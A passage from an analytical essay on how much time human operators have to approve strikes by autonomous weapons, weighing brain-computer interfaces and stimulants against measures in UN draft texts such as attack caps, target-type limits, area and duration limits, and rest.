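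But the army would have to show that a reactive BCI would solve its problem. If the enemy's advantage came from computers, a weapon that waited for a human brain to respond would still be slower. If it came from reactive BCIs, the army could respond with decoys, better cover, or automated defenses that shoot only at incoming weapons, none of which requires giving up conscious decisions about attacking people. The uncooperative enemy weakens Koecke's first reply as a prediction about who would gain an advantage, but does little to support using a reactive BCI.

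Her second reply works well for planned strikes. The operator has forty seconds to decide about the truck beside the farmhouse, but the law doesn't set that limit. If the drone has fuel for another hour, the commander could follow the truck and let the operator ask who has used it today. The truck might escape, and another mission would have to wait for the drone, but the army can choose to accept those drawbacks. Davis and colleagues also suggest that adversaries might respond to enhanced soldiers with more autonomous weapons, in which case speeding up operators could cause the problem it was meant to solve.

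Missile defense is a harder case for Koecke, because the attacker sets the pace. Suppose a missile flying at one kilometer per second appears 20 kilometers from a ship. It will arrive in 20 seconds, so if the crew must fire at least eight seconds before impact, they have 12 seconds to decide. They did not choose that deadline, so it would be unfair to say they created it.

Even here, augmenting the operator helps little. The operator has time for only one ten-second decision in the 12 seconds. If six missiles arrive together, the operator needs 60 seconds by hand, or 57.6 with the BCI from the earlier example. A rested crew will notice the missiles sooner than an exhausted one, and a stimulant may help if no rested crew is available, but neither would let one operator make all six decisions in time.

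The crew can instead make most of the judgments beforehand. They can decide when to switch the system on, which directions it may fire in, and how fast an object must be moving to count as a missile. An incoming missile carries no civilians and does not surrender, so the crew have less to verify and weigh at the last moment. They still have to consider where debris might fall and whether an airliner could match the settings. The Patriot errors show that a system allowed to shoot only at threats can still mistake a friendly aircraft for one. A radar picket farther out would also help. Detecting the missile at 60 kilometers would give the crew 60 seconds before impact without changing the human or the software.

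Missile defense is therefore a good argument for letting machines act quickly against a narrow class of objects, but not for letting them act as quickly against a truck.

### Ways to preserve time

Armies can give operators more time to decide in several ways, some of which appear in the UN drafts on autonomous weapons. The December 2025 rolling text by the GGE on LAWS has the most detailed list, although most of the items are things states "should" do.

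| Measure | Main cost | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before firing, or slower software | Targets escape, and the enemy may fire first | Discussed by Enemark; not in the December draft |
| Cap on the number of attacks | A large enemy attack can exceed the cap | December draft; Koecke mentions a cap per period of time |
| Limits on types of target | The army gives up some lawful targets | December draft; a stricter version from the ICRC |
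| Limits on area and duration | Someone must renew the mission as the fighting moves | December draft |
| Approval in advance | The facts may change before the strike | Turkey's position at the UN |
| More operators | Staff, training and coordination | Not in the December draft |
| Rest | More crews or fewer missions | US military regulations; not in the December draft |

A delay helps only if the operator can use it. Two extra seconds do little for someone already reviewing another target, but ten seconds with a clear picture might be enough to recognize a hoe. The delay could also vary with the target, from none for an incoming missile to several minutes for a parked truck. That would avoid much of the military disadvantage that Enemark worries about.

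The wording of a cap also affects how much time someone has to review each attack. Under a limit of six attacks an hour, a weapon could carry out all six in the first minute, leaving ten seconds for each. A minimum gap of ten minutes would allow the same number per hour and give someone time to look at the result of one strike before the next. Koecke's version, a limit on how many targets a gun can shoot within a given time, is closer to a minimum gap than a simple total is.

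Limits on targets can save more time than any of the devices because they reduce the number of decisions. If they cut the 5,000 decisions an hour to 300, one operator could spend ten seconds on each and finish in 50 minutes. In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and military radars. It had difficulty imagining realistic combat in which using such weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against fighters who were wounded or surrendering, and a surrender takes time to recognize.

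This restriction would require the army to give up autonomous attacks on infantry and on civilian vehicles that fighters are using, and to send people to deal with them instead. The December draft, which would limit "types of targets" and restrict use to "military objects", is looser because it does not add "by nature". Both versions depend on the software recognizing targets correctly, since a weapon that mistakes farm trucks for army trucks will attack them even if only army trucks are permitted targets.

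Limits on area and duration make it more likely that the facts behind an approval still hold when the weapon strikes. A weapon confined to two square kilometers of empty desert for 30 minutes is less likely to encounter a farmer than one that can roam for a day. The December draft also recommends that a weapon not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. Otherwise a machine-learning system could gradually widen the limits an operator had approved.

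The same draft has a weaker provision on stopping an attack. Under it, weapons should be capable of timely deactivation "and/or" have a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a state could comply by fitting a timer even if nobody could call off an attack before it ran out.

Approval in advance works best against things that change slowly, such as a fixed radar site. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey wanted to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorized, and opposed reading the text as a demand for constant direct control. This is reasonable for navigation and some kinds of self-protection, but less so as time passes after the approval, because a truck that carried ammunition at noon may carry vegetables at two. Enemark quotes a Raytheon executive who raised a more extreme possibility in 2022, that pilots might send armed drones close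 to an enemy position to "just fire at will". Someone would have approved the mission without anyone judging the individual attacks.

Adding operators is the most direct way to handle the 5,000 decisions, and also the most expensive. Keeping fourteen operators on duty in eight-hour shifts takes 42 people a day, not counting cover for breaks and holidays. Someone would also have to track the strikes as a whole, since two that each seem acceptable could together destroy a town's only two bridges. Current plans would instead give each operator more to control. Loyal Wingmen would increase the number of weapons each pilot supervises, and Davis and colleagues see BCIs partly as a way for one soldier to command a swarm, so that an army could send fewer troops.

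They similarly suggest that if a stimulant kept troops alert for 48 hours, a unit could keep up a faster tempo without rotating people out to rest. Time gained through augmentation may therefore go into more missions rather than more careful ones. An army that wants better judgment would have to set that time aside, for example by keeping the ten-second review even when a BCI makes 9.6 seconds possible.

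Rest restores abilities that stimulants may leave impaired, though it doesn't slow the machine. Rest is easier to arrange for a drone operator in a control room than for a pilot alone in a fighter, because a colleague can usually take over.

States may agree on few of these measures. Human Rights Watch reported that Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the expert group's final report of September 2026, which lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A time limit or boundary is less useful when the weapon is unpredictable, because the operator may not know what it will do within those limits.

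The following week, at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Austria warned at the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. If Russia's view prevails, one state could meet its own standard by limiting where and when its weapons attack, while another could meet its own by leaving its weapons unrestricted and giving the operator a drug and a faster way to fire.
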